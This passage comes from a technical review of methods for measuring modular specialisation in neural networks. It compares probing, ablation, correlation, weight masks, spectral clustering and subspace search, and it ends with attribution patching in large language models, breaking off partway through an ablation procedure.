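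Removing the mathematics experts lowered accuracy by 0.16 on mathematics problems and by 0.11 on general questions, so they failed the test when scored by accuracy. The same lesion appeared selective when scored by the probability the model gave to correct solutions, but not after Salomone and colleagues took the margin of error into account. Removing the programming experts had no measurable effect on accuracy on 60 programming problems but made the text of programming problems much harder for the model to predict. Only the Arabic family passed on a second set of texts and under the stricter statistical rule. The accuracy tests were small (25 problems for mathematics), so some of these reversals may be noise. A lesion result for the two-digit network should probably include both the accuracy for each digit and the probability the readout gives to the right digit, since a large loss of confidence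 can leave accuracy unchanged.

### What else raises or lowers specialisation

Having found that structural modularity alone was not enough, Béna and Goodman varied the environment, the resources and the architecture.

Among the environmental factors, frequent matches between the digits prevented specialisation, and letters from separate sets increased it. Béna and Goodman expect inputs as different as sound and vision to increase it too.

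The resources were the number of units in each module and the number of connections between modules. Cutting either towards its minimum produced specialisation. When each module received its own image, the number of connections mattered most, because information about the other digit could arrive only through them. When both modules received both images, specialisation was much weaker and depended mainly on module size. It appeared when neither module was large enough to recognise both digits alone.

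On the output side, both a shared readout and a bottleneck increased specialisation. With a shared readout, it also appeared under less extreme constraints.

The modest specialisation of small modules with shared images is arguably better evidence that training divided the work than the much higher scores of modules with separate images. With separate images and few connections, even an untrained network can get a high probing score. With shared images, random weights would give both modules scrambled copies of both images, so probes should read the two digits about equally well from each module, giving a score near 0.

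The weak effects need some caution because noise alone can produce average scores of a few hundredths. Béna and Goodman's plots of module size, connections and digit correlation each average over the factor they leave out. Their logarithmic colour scale starts at a score of 0.01, so a tenfold difference between two low-scoring regions could mean very little.

### One score for different divisions of labour

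With separate outputs, the networks often settled on one module that decided the answer and another that supplied context. In a constructed version of this case, module 0 holds only the first digit, while module 1 holds both digits and makes the decisions. Suppose the probes are perfect, a joint readout can use either copy of the first digit, and each digit accounts for half the variance of module 1's activity. The measures then give these corrected links:

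| Measure | Module 0: digit 0, digit 1 | Module 1: digit 0, digit 1 | F⁰ | F¹ | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ablation | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

All three measures give the same specialisation score, but they imply different roles for the modules. The probes indicate that module 0 is a specialist and module 1 a generalist. Under ablation, module 0 appears to do nothing and module 1 appears to be the specialist, because blanking either module leaves a copy of the first digit in the other.

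When both modules hold equally good copies of a digit, probing gives two strong links to that digit and ablation gives two weak ones. The score F depends on the difference between the two modules' links, which is zero in both cases. Curves of F can therefore agree closely while the measures disagree about which module does what. Comparing the four links reveals the redundancy, which plotting the curves together never does.

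None of the rows shows that module 1's output determines the answer. To detect this, one can count how often each module's output determines the answer, as Béna and Goodman did in their supplement, and then split the count by parity. In a network that divides the task by digit, module 0 determines the answer when the parities match and module 1 does when they differ. If one module always determines the answer, it does so in both cases. The count without this split is less useful, because two modules that each determine the answer half the time might be dividing the task by parity or by something else.

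### A weak signal that is easy to read

Correlation can miss information that a probe can decode perfectly. In a constructed module of 25 units, 15 units vary with the first digit, each with a variance of 0.04. Each of the other ten has an activation 0.1 higher when the second digit takes one particular value. Differences in handwriting add noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every unit.

The 15 units contribute a variance of 0.6, the ten units 0.009, and handwriting 0.0025. After subtracting each unit's average, the correlation between states is about 0.98 when the first digit is fixed and 0.01 when the second is fixed. This gives F⁰ = 0.97, which indicates almost complete specialization. But a step of 0.1 is ten times the noise, so a linear probe can identify the second digit almost every time. If it identifies the first digit equally well, probing gives F⁰ = 0. The network's readout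 could use the weak signal just as easily, since an outgoing weight of 10 would turn a step of 0.1 into a step of 1.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a network trained to classify its inputs by two independent features. A weighted sum can compute the easy feature, while the hard one requires several steps. The network classified new inputs perfectly on both. In the layer just before the output, where both features need only a linear readout, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%.

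Part of the gap arises because networks tend to learn easy features first, and features learned first take up more of the variance. Training on the hard feature beforehand narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Another part arises because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways that are not linear transformations of one another, which spreads the variance over more directions.

Dividing each unit's activity by its standard deviation would largely correct the bias in the constructed example, lowering F⁰ from 0.97 to 0.24. It would help less in the trained network, because even the units that carried the hard feature mostly varied with the easy one. The bias can also distort comparisons between networks. A network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature, although it computed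 both features equally well.

In the standard two-digit task, the two digits are equally difficult, so this bias shouldn't favour one over the other, but it may well hide the comparison between them. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which reports the original experiments, includes among its hard features whether a sum is odd or even, the same property of the two digits that the parity rule depends on. The experiments also found biases towards more common features and biases that depended on a feature's position in a sequence, so correlations need extra care when one digit appears more often or earlier than the other.

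### A strong response that the network ignores

In the opposite case, a signal accounts for much of a module's activity but has no effect on the answer. In another constructed example, half the units in module 0 follow the first digit and half follow the second, equally strongly, but the units that follow the second digit have outgoing weights of zero. Correlation gives a link of 0.5 to each digit, and a probe decodes both perfectly, so the module is a generalist by both measures.

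Béna and Goodman's ablation does not settle the question, because it trains a new readout, which can use units that the network's own readout does not. A better test keeps the original readout and replaces the activity of one half with its activity on a randomly chosen pair of images. If the intact network follows the parity rule perfectly, and only the first half of module 0 gives the readout information about the first digit, then after that half's activity is replaced, the network is right 20% of the time when the original parities match and 60% of the time when they differ, so accuracy falls from 1 to 0.4. Replacing the other half's activity leaves accuracy at 1.

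*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a comparable mismatch in a recurrent network with two interacting states, trained on puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes. Probes found information about the overall path through a maze in both states, but copying one state from another run transferred the intermediate path more strongly than copying the other. Deleting the directions the probes had found did about as little damage as deleting random ones, while intervening on a whole state had much larger effects.

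The timing of a test can produce the same mismatch. Huang and Chang's object-counting network reads the final count from a summary position. Probes could decode the count there with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but copying that position's activity from one image to another changed the answer only when it was done in the final layers, perhaps because the layers in between were still writing new information into that position. A recurrent module could overwrite an early state in the same way, so it is safest to probe and ablate at the same time step before concluding that the results conflict.

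Probing results can't be used to tell where in a network interventions will work, or the reverse. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes two models. In one, probes succeeded throughout the layers, but interventions worked only in a small region. In the other, probes pointed to particular layers, but changing the activity along a single direction had no effect.

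### Grouping units by input or by output

All these comparisons use predefined modules. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, instead asked whether different measures identify the same modules. They trained 270 simple networks to recognise single handwritten digits and kept the 249 that reached at least 80% accuracy. Each had two hidden layers of 64 units.

For every pair of units in a layer, they measured similarity in four ways. Two concern the input:

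- whether the units' activations vary together across images;
- whether the units respond to changes in the same pixels.

The others concern the output:

- whether changes in the two units affect the ten output scores in similar ways;
- whether the effect of one unit on the network's error depends on the activity of the other.

For example, two units that both respond to a loop at the top of a digit would be similar by input, but different by output if one raises the score for 9 and the other raises the score for 8.

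Lange and colleagues used each measure with and without a correction for the units' overall strength, which gave eight tables of similarities. They then divided the units into the groups that maximized Q, with similarities in place of connections. The two input-side methods produced similar groups, and so did the two output-side methods, but the input-side groups had little in common with the output-side groups.

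Lange and colleagues had expected all eight versions to agree, but they disagreed. The versions disagreed slightly more on 500 untrained networks, so training did not create the disagreement. Recognising a single digit may not divide into separate jobs, in which case there were no clear modules for the methods to agree on. Because Lange and colleagues grouped whole units, they could not have found modules that share units, such as the subspaces that Saha and colleagues describe.

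Two differences between the studies help reconcile Lange and colleagues' finding that measures disagree with Béna and Goodman's finding that they agree. First, in Béna and Goodman's two-digit network with separate images and outputs, the wiring ties each module's input to its own output, whereas a fully connected layer has no such constraint. Second, Béna and Goodman's three measures are similar in one respect. Probing and ablation use new readouts and correlation uses none, so one could calculate all three after deleting the network's original output layer. None of them directly tests how a module affects the answers that the network was trained to give, so their agreement leaves open the comparison on which Lange and colleagues found disagreement.

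A related gap appears in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025), which applied Q to the correlations between units in networks trained to separate two chaotic signals. Networks also trained to reduce the information shared by two groups of units had a Q of 0.375. In these networks, an index of how separately the groups connected to the two outputs averaged 0.173, compared with 0.021 in networks trained without that goal. Q and the index are not directly comparable, but the index varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 0.151) that the output connections of some networks were probably barely separated.

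A network can also have a high Q for similarities when its groups of units don't do separate jobs. Dropout raised this Q more than any other setting Lange and colleagues tried, although they had predicted it would fall. The rise occurred because dropout made the units within each group behave almost identically. Removing a single unit is least informative when other units behave almost the same way.

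The table lists what each measure requires and what it cannot detect. It also includes the swapping test because that is the only measure that uses the network's own answers.

| Measure | Needs | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural modularity, Q | The wiring and a boundary between modules | How far connections stay inside modules | What the modules do, and how much each connection carries |
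| Probing | Hidden states, labels, a new classifier and an untrained network for comparison | Which digits a classifier can read from one module | Whether the network uses them, and whether the module or the probe recognised them |
| Ablation with a new readout | A joint readout, replacement activity and random lesions for comparison | Which digits the readout cannot identify without the module | Digits with a copy elsewhere, and whether the original output uses them |
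| Hidden-state correlation | Hidden states and independently varying digits | Which digit accounts for most of the module's activity | Weak signals, combinations of digits, and whether anything uses the response |
| Swapping activity with the original readout | Donor inputs and a network that performs the task well | Whether the network's answer depends on the swapped signal | Signals with a backup elsewhere, and information the network holds but does not use |

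## Finding modules that are not marked in advance

Unlike the two-digit network, most trained networks have no marked modules, so the experimenter must first find candidates to measure. Even 50 units can be split into two equal groups in about 63 trillion ways, and some of those splits will look like a division of labour by chance. The experimenter therefore has to test the chosen candidates on fresh data and run the same search where there should be nothing to find.

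### Learning a mask for one job

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for modules among a network's weights. They argue that units can be mere wires, which two computations may share even when they use different weights. Their method finds a set of weights that is enough for one chosen job:

1. Train the network on the whole task and freeze its weights.
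2. Choose a sub-function, usually by keeping only part of the training data, such as the addition problems from a mixture of addition and multiplication.
3. Give each weight a learnable number lᵢ that sets the probability of keeping it, 1/(1 + e^(−lᵢ)). This probability starts at 0.9.
4. Draw random on/off masks from these probabilities, run the masked network on the chosen job, and adjust the numbers lᵢ to reduce the error plus a penalty, α Σ lᵢ.
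5. At the end, keep every weight whose probability is above 0.5 and remove the others.

The masks are on/off because a mask that could shrink or enlarge weights might change what the network computes. An on/off choice has no useful gradient for training, so Csordás and colleagues use the on/off mask when they run the network and a smooth approximation when they calculate the training updates.

The result depends on the penalty α. A penalty that is too small leaves useless weights in the mask, so two jobs seem to share more weights than they do, while one that is too large removes weights required for the job. Csordás and colleagues chose α by training masks on the full task with increasing penalties until performance began to fall, then reducing the penalty slightly.

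One can compare the masks for two tasks by dividing the number of weights they share by the number that appear in at least one mask, or by the number in the smaller mask. The two ratios can differ a lot. In one network, multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition. Even if multiplication had used all of addition's weights, the first ratio would have been 1/3.8 = 0.26, while the second would have been 1.

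Csordás and colleagues prefer removal tests because nobody knows how much sharing to expect. They removed the weights in one job's mask, kept all the others, and tested both jobs. They ran this test on two tasks with two-digit numbers, in a feedforward network and in an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. In the first task, the network either added or multiplied two numbers, using the same input and output units for both operations. In the second, it performed two separate additions, each with its own input and output units. All answers were modulo 100, so random guessing would be right 1% of the time. The intact networks were almost always right.

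| Task | Weights removed | Feedforward accuracy: job 1, job 2 | LSTM accuracy: job 1, job 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition (job 1) or multiplication (job 2) | Mask for addition | 13%, 69% | 2%, 6% |
| Addition (job 1) or multiplication (job 2) | Mask for multiplication | 20%, 17% | 1%, 2% |
| Two separate additions | Mask for the first | 20%, 94% | 2%, 100% |
| Two separate additions | Mask for the second | 92%, 21% | 99%, 2% |

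The separation is much clearer between the two additions than between addition and multiplication, so the networks had in effect learned the same operation twice. Csordás and colleagues conclude that whether two jobs share weights depends more on where their inputs and outputs are than on how similar the jobs are. They argue that to reuse one adder, the network would have to bring both pairs of numbers to it and send the answers to different places. Ordinary weights transform data whenever they move it, which makes such routing hard to learn.

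The two-digit network's two sub-functions are also the same operation, digit recognition, applied to different inputs. The losses in the table give specialisation scores of about 0.73 for the feedforward network's two additions and 0.98 for the LSTM's. A network that reused one digit recogniser for both images would score low, although many engineers would consider it the more modular design.

Because the method so often found little sharing, Csordás and colleagues checked that it could detect sharing. They copied the input and output weights of one addition to the other, which made the two additions indistinguishable in the hidden layers. The masks then overlapped almost completely in those layers. In another experiment, a network learned a series of tasks, each of which was to read digit images with the pixels scrambled in a different way. Only the first layer needed to change between tasks,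 yet the tasks shared less than 20% of their weights as long as the network had spare capacity.

They also trained masks on a set of photographs with one of its ten classes left out. Accuracy on the missing class fell by 40 to 60% in a small network and by almost 100% for some classes in a 110-layer network. Without the weights specific to aeroplanes, the small network tended to label aeroplanes as birds or ships, which often share their blue background. These falls may exaggerate how separate the classes are. When the training data contain no aeroplanes, a weight that raises the score for "aeroplane" can only cause errors, so training tends to remove it even if it has some other minor use.

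### Masks that create what they find

Training a mask is a very powerful search. The 1,250 connections inside the modules of the two-digit network alone allow about 10³⁷⁶ different masks. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge earlier work in which masks trained on frozen random weights produced networks that performed well above chance. A masked network that does a job therefore doesn't show that the original network did it the same way, or even could do it.

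To check for this, they applied each mask to only about half of the layers. If the masked layers had begun to compute something new, the unmasked layers should no longer have been able to use the results. Performance fell only slightly, except in a large feedforward network on the two additions. A smaller version of that network behaved like the others. This is decent evidence that masking mostly preserved the original computation. An untrained network with the same wiring would be a useful control.

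Two masks trained separately for the same job were also very similar, sharing 93% of the weights that appeared in either. But a mask shows only one set of weights that can do the job, and there may be others. In the network with two additions, Csordás and colleagues removed one addition's weights from the hidden layers and left the input and output layers intact. Accuracy on both additions stayed at around 90%. They suspect that the network contained several subnetworks that could each do the job.

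### Clusters in the graph of weights

Training a mask requires someone to name the job first. Filan, Hod and colleagues (2020), in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, instead looked for candidates using only the weights. They treated each unit as a point in a graph and joined units in neighbouring layers by edges, with the absolute value of the weight as the strength of the edge. A standard method called spectral clustering then divided the units into k clusters, aiming for a low value of

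n-cut = Σ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

where W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the edges that leave cluster Xᵢ, and vol(Xᵢ) is the total strength of all the edges at its units, counting an edge between two of them twice. Dividing the n-cut by k gives the average share of a cluster's connection strength that leads out of the cluster.

The networks had four hidden layers of 256 units, and the experimenters had pruned them until 90% of their weights were zero. For comparison, they shuffled the weights within each layer 320 times and clustered every shuffled network. With four clusters, networks trained with dropout on images of clothing had an average n-cut of 1.73, against 2.01 after shuffling, so on average 43% of a cluster's connection strength led outside it instead of 50%. All ten networks had a lower n-cut than all their shuffled versions. Of ten networks trained without dropout on photographs,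 only one had a lower n-cut than all its shuffled versions, and five had a higher n-cut than all of theirs.

The results were similar with 4, 7 and 10 clusters, but with 2 clusters, no network trained on digits or clothing was unusually clusterable.

Even the most clusterable of these networks is far from modular in the structural sense. If all connections in the two-digit network have the same strength, its n-cut is 1 − 2Q, and at p = 0.1 only 9% of a module's connection strength leads outside the module. Béna and Goodman still found little specialisation at that level of structural modularity. The comparison is rough, because the two-digit network is recurrent and has two clusters, while the other is layered and has four, but it is a good reason not to assume that the clusters have separate functions.

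### Lesioning the clusters

To find out whether the clusters mattered, Filan and colleagues divided one clothing network into ten clusters and split these by layer, because a cluster that runs through the whole network is too large to remove informatively. They then cut off the input to each part in turn. They called a part important if it met three criteria:

- removing it lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point;
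- the loss was greater than for every one of 100 random sets of the same number of units from the same layer;
- it contained at least 5% of the layer's units.

Nine of the 24 parts were important. Here are some of the results, with losses in percentage points:

| Layer | Share of the layer's units | Loss from removing the part | Average loss from random sets | Important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.5% | 18.7 | 0.4 | Yes |
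| 1 | 31.9% | 10.2 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 2 | 46.1% | 3.5 | 0.4 | Yes |
| 2 | 24.2% | 0.6 | 0.1 | No |
| 3 | 52.7% | 4.3 | −0.2 | Yes |
| 4 | 21.9% | 0.5 | 0.3 | No |

Chance cannot explain these results. If a part were no different from a random set, ablating it would do more damage than ablating any of the 100 random sets about once in 101 tests, so we would expect about 0.24 such parts among 24 by chance. There were 14, although five of them caused too small a loss to count as important.

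Redundancy could explain some of them, though. Dropout had trained this network to work with random units missing, which is presumably why removing a random half of the third layer did no harm. If a cluster consists of units that do almost the same thing, removing it takes out every copy, while removing a random set usually leaves some copies in place. Such a cluster would pass all three criteria without performing a distinct sub-function. The criteria also use only overall accuracy, so they can't show what a cluster does.

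Filan and colleagues also removed parts in pairs to work out which ones pass information to which, but the results are difficult to interpret. Removing the large part of layer 3 in the table lowered performance by 4.3 points, and removing another large part in layer 4 lowered it by 2.8, but removing both lowered it by about 24. The two parts may be strongly linked, or the network may have been close to collapse once the layer 3 part was gone, since removing at least one of 50 random sets of the same size in layer 4 then did as much damage as removing the chosen part.

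The researchers had expected clusters to form because different regions of the network process different types of input. When they trained networks on mixtures of two kinds of image, some mixtures made the network more clusterable than either kind alone, and others did not.

### Important clusters and typical clusters

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) extended the lesion experiments to larger networks and added a second way to build the graph, in which units have a strong edge if their activity is correlated. They compared each cluster, again split by layer, with 19 random sets of the same size. They summarised each network in two ways, which often gave conflicting results.

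The first summary ranks each cluster against the 19 random sets by the damage it does. A cluster that does more damage than all 19 gets p = 0.025, and one that does less than all 19 gets p = 0.975. The score is the average of −log p, which is 0.98 if clusters are no different from random sets. Across 20 combinations of network and clustering method, the score for loss of accuracy ranged from 1.10 to 2.54. Hod and colleagues report that these scores were significantly high after correcting for the number of tests.

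The score can be high even when most clusters are unimportant, because first place contributes 3.69 to the average and last place only 0.03. If 40% of clusters ranked first and 60% ranked last, the score would be about 1.49, well above 0.98, although most clusters mattered less than any random set.

The second summary compares the damage x from a cluster with the average damage μ from its random sets, using 2x/(x + μ), which is 1 when x and μ are equal. The average over clusters was below 1 in 13 of the 20 combinations. Hod and colleagues conclude that clustering finds an unusual number of important groups, but that a typical group is not necessarily important.

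This second measure has its own bias. Suppose half the clusters do no damage and the other half do twice the average damage of random sets. The clusters then do as much damage on average as the random sets, but their values are 0 and 1.33, which average 0.67. An average below 1 may therefore mean only that the damage varies a lot between clusters.

Hod and colleagues also tested whether the units in a cluster had something in common. If a cluster served particular classes of image, removing it should have reduced accuracy on some classes much more than on others. In general it didn't, and the losses were often more even across classes than when random sets of units were removed. But when they generated an image to excite all the units in a cluster together, they usually succeeded better than with random sets, so the units seemed to respond to related features. This result is partly circular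 for clusters built from correlated activity, since units that are active together should be easy to excite together. In one set of networks, clusters based on activity scored much higher than those based on weights. In the large VGG networks, however, clusters based on weights had similarly high scores, which circularity can't explain.

One of their demonstrations resembles the two-digit task. Without marking any modules in advance, they trained networks on images of two digits squeezed side by side, with the last digit of their sum as the answer. Almost all the clusters in the first layer responded mainly to one half of the image, while random sets of units showed this preference much less. The demonstration covers only the first layer, where units connect directly to pixels, so it does not show that each cluster recognised a digit.

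To test the role of redundancy, Hod and colleagues retrained one type of network without dropout or a penalty on large weights, which should have left fewer duplicate units. The rank score rose for two of the four clustering methods and fell for the other two, so redundancy is probably not the whole explanation, but it remains a plausible part of it. Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, concludes from this line of work that only some of the groups found by clustering are important and coherent.

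### How a rotation hides modules

Clustering whole units can't find modules that share units. Suppose that job A depends on a signal s and job B on a signal t, and that each signal is 1 or −1 at random. Instead of storing one signal each, two units store mixtures:

u₁ = (s + t)/√2 and u₂ = (s − t)/√2

The next layer can recover s as (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and t as (u₁ − u₂)/√2, so the network does both jobs perfectly. Setting u₁ to zero leaves only u₂, which is 0 whenever s and t are equal. In those cases the network has to guess on both jobs, and in the others it is still right. Setting u₂ to zero has the same effect when the signals differ. A rotation of 45 degrees turns the two units into two new directions that carry s and t separately, and the experimenter can remove either direction instead of a unit:

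| Set to zero | Accuracy on job A | Accuracy on job B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| Unit 1 | 75% | 75% |
| Unit 2 | 75% | 75% |
| Direction carrying s | 50% | 100% |
| Direction carrying t | 100% | 50% |

Lesioning units suggests that the network is not modular at all, but lesioning directions in the same network shows a perfect double dissociation.

### Searching for the right directions

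Saha and colleagues turned this idea into a search. They multiply the hidden state h by a matrix Q and divide the result into three blocks of coordinates, one for job A, one for job B, and a remainder for everything else. They allow three kinds of matrix:

- A permutation only reorders the units, so it can find modules made of whole units.
- An orthogonal matrix rotates the activation space and keeps all lengths and angles. It can find modules that share units, as long as their directions are at right angles.
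- An invertible matrix may also stretch and skew the space, so the modules' directions need not be at right angles. A limit on the condition number, the ratio of the largest stretch to the smallest, keeps it from exaggerating tiny differences without bound.

Each kind includes the one before it, since every permutation matrix is orthogonal and every orthogonal matrix is invertible. The most restrictive kind that works therefore shows how the network arranges its modules.

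For recurrent networks, they freeze the network and train Q together with two linear readouts, f_A and f_B, to minimise

L = L_task(f_A(z_A), y_A) + L_task(f_B(z_B), y_B) + λ L_reg

where z_A and z_B are the blocks for the two jobs, y_A and y_B are the correct outputs, and the last term keeps Q within the chosen kind. This rewards each block for containing enough information for its own job. It does not penalise a block for also containing information about the other job, so a good result on this objective does not guarantee a double dissociation.

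The test is a lesion. At every time step, the experimenter transforms the hidden state, sets one block to zero, transforms it back and lets the network continue. If Δ_sel is the loss of accuracy on the job that a lesion should impair, and Δ_col is the collateral loss on the other job, the double-dissociation index is

DDI = max(min(Δ_sel,A, Δ_sel,B) − max(Δ_col,A, Δ_col,B), 0)

The score is the weaker of the two intended effects minus the worse of the two side effects. This is stricter than the specialisation score F, which averages the four links, so one strong effect can make up for a weak one.

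Saha and colleagues trained ten tanh networks to judge either the motion or the colour of a noisy stimulus, depending on a cue. These are the average accuracies for invertible maps:

| Removed | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.872 | 0.872 |
| Motion subspace | 0.508 | 0.836 |
| Colour subspace | 0.846 | 0.558 |
| Remainder | 0.724 | 0.720 |

The intended losses are 0.364 and 0.314, and the side effects are 0.036 and 0.026, which gives an index of 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. The index cannot approach 1 here because each judgement has only two possible answers, and a lesion that reduces the network to guessing causes a loss of 0.372. The result is about three quarters of that ceiling, which it makes sense to report with the index. The last row shows that the remainder contributes to both jobs, so the network has two fairly separate parts and a good deal of shared machinery.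 Neither permutations nor rotations gave an index noticeably above zero in these networks.

Results from the same networks show why the search needs whole subspaces. A regression found single directions that predicted the strength of the motion and the colour well (R² of 0.77 and 0.76), but removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

### Networks trained on eleven tasks

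Saha and colleagues studied networks of 256 units trained on 11 cognitive tasks at once, concentrating on two tasks with little in common. One requires the network to respond in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and the other to report the stronger of two stimuli. They compared networks with tanh units to networks with softplus units, whose output is always positive. In their simplest search for modules, they assigned units to the two tasks by fractional task variance.

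| Candidate modules | Softplus: DDI | Tanh: DDI |
|---|---|---|
| Units chosen by fractional task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces found by rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces found by an invertible map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Training a permutation to choose better units raised the tanh score only to 0.08. In the softplus networks, choosing whole units was enough to give a clear double dissociation. The activation function therefore seems to affect whether modules line up with units. A test of single units would have wrongly suggested that only the softplus networks had separate parts for the two tasks.

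If a brain arranged its modules as the tanh networks do, injury to any group of neurons would tend to impair both jobs, and neurologists might never see one impaired without the other.

The search doesn't always find the best map. In the softplus column, the score fell from 0.73 for rotations to 0.70 for invertible maps, but every rotation is an invertible map, so the best invertible map must score at least as high as the best rotation. A low score is therefore weaker evidence against modules than a high score is for them.

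Saha and colleagues tested the content and style subspaces of pretrained vision models by looking at each picture's 99 nearest neighbours. In one vision model with an invertible map, neighbours in the style subspace shared the picture's style 16 times as often as neighbours in the content subspace did. With a permutation, the ratio was only 1.1. They obtained similar results for grammar and meaning in pretrained language models, although the paraphrases they used to test meaning often shared words with the original sentence.

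These tests use retrieval and correlation, not lesions, so they show that the two kinds of information are separable but not that the model uses them separately. Saha and colleagues suggest removing the content subspace next and checking whether the model can no longer recognise objects but can still judge texture.

### Searching until modules appear

A flexible enough search may create the separation it reports. An invertible map of a 256-unit network has 65,536 adjustable numbers, and the experimenter can also vary the size of the subspaces and the limit on stretching. Saha and colleagues also select for separation during training. Every 100 rounds, they check how much the two lesions damage their intended jobs, and they keep the map with the largest total. Their scores of 0.70 and 0.47 for invertible maps are also the best across all the settings they tried.

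The final scores come from 500 held-out trials per task, which limits the effect of this selection. With 500 trials, the standard error of an accuracy is at most 0.022. Choosing the best of several settings could therefore inflate an index by several hundredths, enough to cast doubt on the 0.08 for permutations in tanh networks but not on the 0.47.

Testing on held-out trials can't reveal that the map has imposed a separation on the network if that separation works on every trial. Saha and colleagues used several controls to check for this. In the ten networks that judged motion or colour, they replaced each learned map with 100 random ones that stretched the space by the same amounts in random directions. They also trained new maps after shuffling the correct answers.

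| Map | Average DDI |
|---|---|
| Trained on the correct answers | 0.261 |
| Random, with the same stretching | 0.0009 |
| Trained on shuffled answers | 0.010 |

The random maps are a weak control because they are not optimised, and removing a few random directions from a large network rarely does much harm. Shuffled answers are a better control because the search runs in full, though it may fail only because there is nothing real to find.

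Pairs of tasks that share a computation are the strongest control, because the network answers correctly and the search runs in full, but there should still be no clean separation. In the networks trained on 11 tasks, Saha and colleagues paired a task that compares two stimuli with a version that added a delay, and with a version that required ignoring some of the input. Even with the most favourable settings, the index for these pairs never exceeded 0.052 in softplus networks or 0.002 in tanh networks. If the search's flexibility alone could produce a double dissociation, it should have produced one for these pairs too.

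A similar control worked for the vision model. The procedure separated the content of digit images from their style, but it failed to separate content from which digit the image showed, as expected, because the content determines the digit. Shuffling the labels for content and style also brought the ratios from the nearest-neighbour test down to about 1. In some settings the learned maps stretched certain directions about 10,000 times more than others, but the separation also appeared with maps that stretched directions much less unevenly.

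The two-digit network would be a good test for all these searches because its boundary is known. One could shuffle the order of its 50 units, or apply a random rotation to its hidden state and adjust the later weights to compensate, and then check whether each search recovers the original modules. After the rotation, a search over units should fail and a search over subspaces should succeed. The densely connected versions, where F is low, would be harder to interpret. A strong separation there might be an artifact of the search, or it might reflect real modules that cross the marked boundary. Running the same search with shuffled digit labels, and on an untrained copy of the network, would help distinguish these cases.

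## Measuring modularity in large language models

A large language model, a network trained to predict the next word of a text, has over a million units that could belong to modules, but no marked boundaries between modules and no agreed list of sub-functions. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, published in August 2026, Han, Andreas, Fedorenko and de Varda based their list on evidence from neuroscience that largely separate networks of brain regions support language, formal reasoning, reasoning about physical objects and reasoning about other people. They found a similar division in six language models. The match with the brain is partly an assumption, because nobody has recorded brain activity during many of their tasks, and they assigned those tasks to the four domains on general grounds.

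### Problems in pairs

Each of the 46 tasks consists of pairs of nearly identical problems with different right answers:

| Domain | Tasks | Original problem and answer | Alternative problem and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | The keys on the table: are | The key on the table: is |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 132 − 129: 3 | 130 − 129: 1 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | A rubber duck in the bath: floats | An iron chain in a pool: sinks |
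| Social reasoning | 9 | Ali won the competition: joyful | Ali lost the competition: sad |

A model gets a pair right only if it prefers the correct answer to both problems, so random guessing scores 25% and a model that always prefers the same answer scores 0%. The six models have 24 to 123 billion parameters. Han and colleagues excluded any task on which a model scored below 60%, since a model that fails a task may have no mechanism for it. The average scores for the four domains were between 81% and 85%.

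### Attribution patching

The candidate units are the neurons in the feed-forward part of each layer, which processes each word position separately. Testing each of them by counterfactual ablation, with its activation on the alternative problem as the replacement, would take 1.3 to 2.5 million runs per pair. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

attribution = (z_original − z_alternative) · g

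where z is the neuron's activation and g is the gradient, the rate at which the model's preference for the right answer changes with that activation. The preference is the score of the right answer minus the score of the answer to the alternative problem.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and its gradient g is 0.3. Its attribution is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.3 = 0.45, so giving it the "key" value should lower the preference for "are" over "is" by about 0.45. A neuron with the same activations but a gradient of 0 has an attribution of 0, because it detects the plural without affecting the verb. A neuron with equal activations for both problems also has an attribution of 0, however large its gradient, because it does not distinguish singular from plural.

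The estimate assumes that the preference changes linearly, an assumption that fails when signals are redundant. For example, when the tanh unit receives an input of 2 from each of two sources, its slope at the total input of 4 is only 0.0013. The estimated effect of removing one source is then 0.0027, while the true effect is 0.035. Attribution patching can therefore miss components that duplicate one another. Averaging the gradient over several points between the two activations largely corrects this but requires more runs.

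Han and colleagues computed the attributions at the last position before the answer and summed them over all the pairs in a task. For each task, they kept the neurons with the highest positive totals, up to 0.1% of the model's neurons (1,311 in the smallest model and 2,523 in the largest).

### Overlap within and across domains

The overlap between two tasks is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Grouping the tasks by overlap alone recovered the four domains fairly well (an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

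If two lists have the same length, an overlap of 12.9% means that they share about 23% of their neurons, and an overlap of 3.0% means that they share about 6%. Two random lists would share 0.1%. Tasks from different domains share far more neurons than they would by chance, but two tasks from the same domain still differ in about three quarters of theirs. A domain in these models is a cluster of partly overlapping lists, a looser grouping than the two groups of units in the two-digit network.

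### Every task's neurons against every other task

High attribution only predicts that a neuron matters, so Han and colleagues ran an ablation for each of the 2,070 ordered pairs of different tasks:

1. Take the list of neurons for one task, the source.
2. Run the model on a problem from another task, the target.
3. Give the listed neurons the activations they have on the target's alternative problem.
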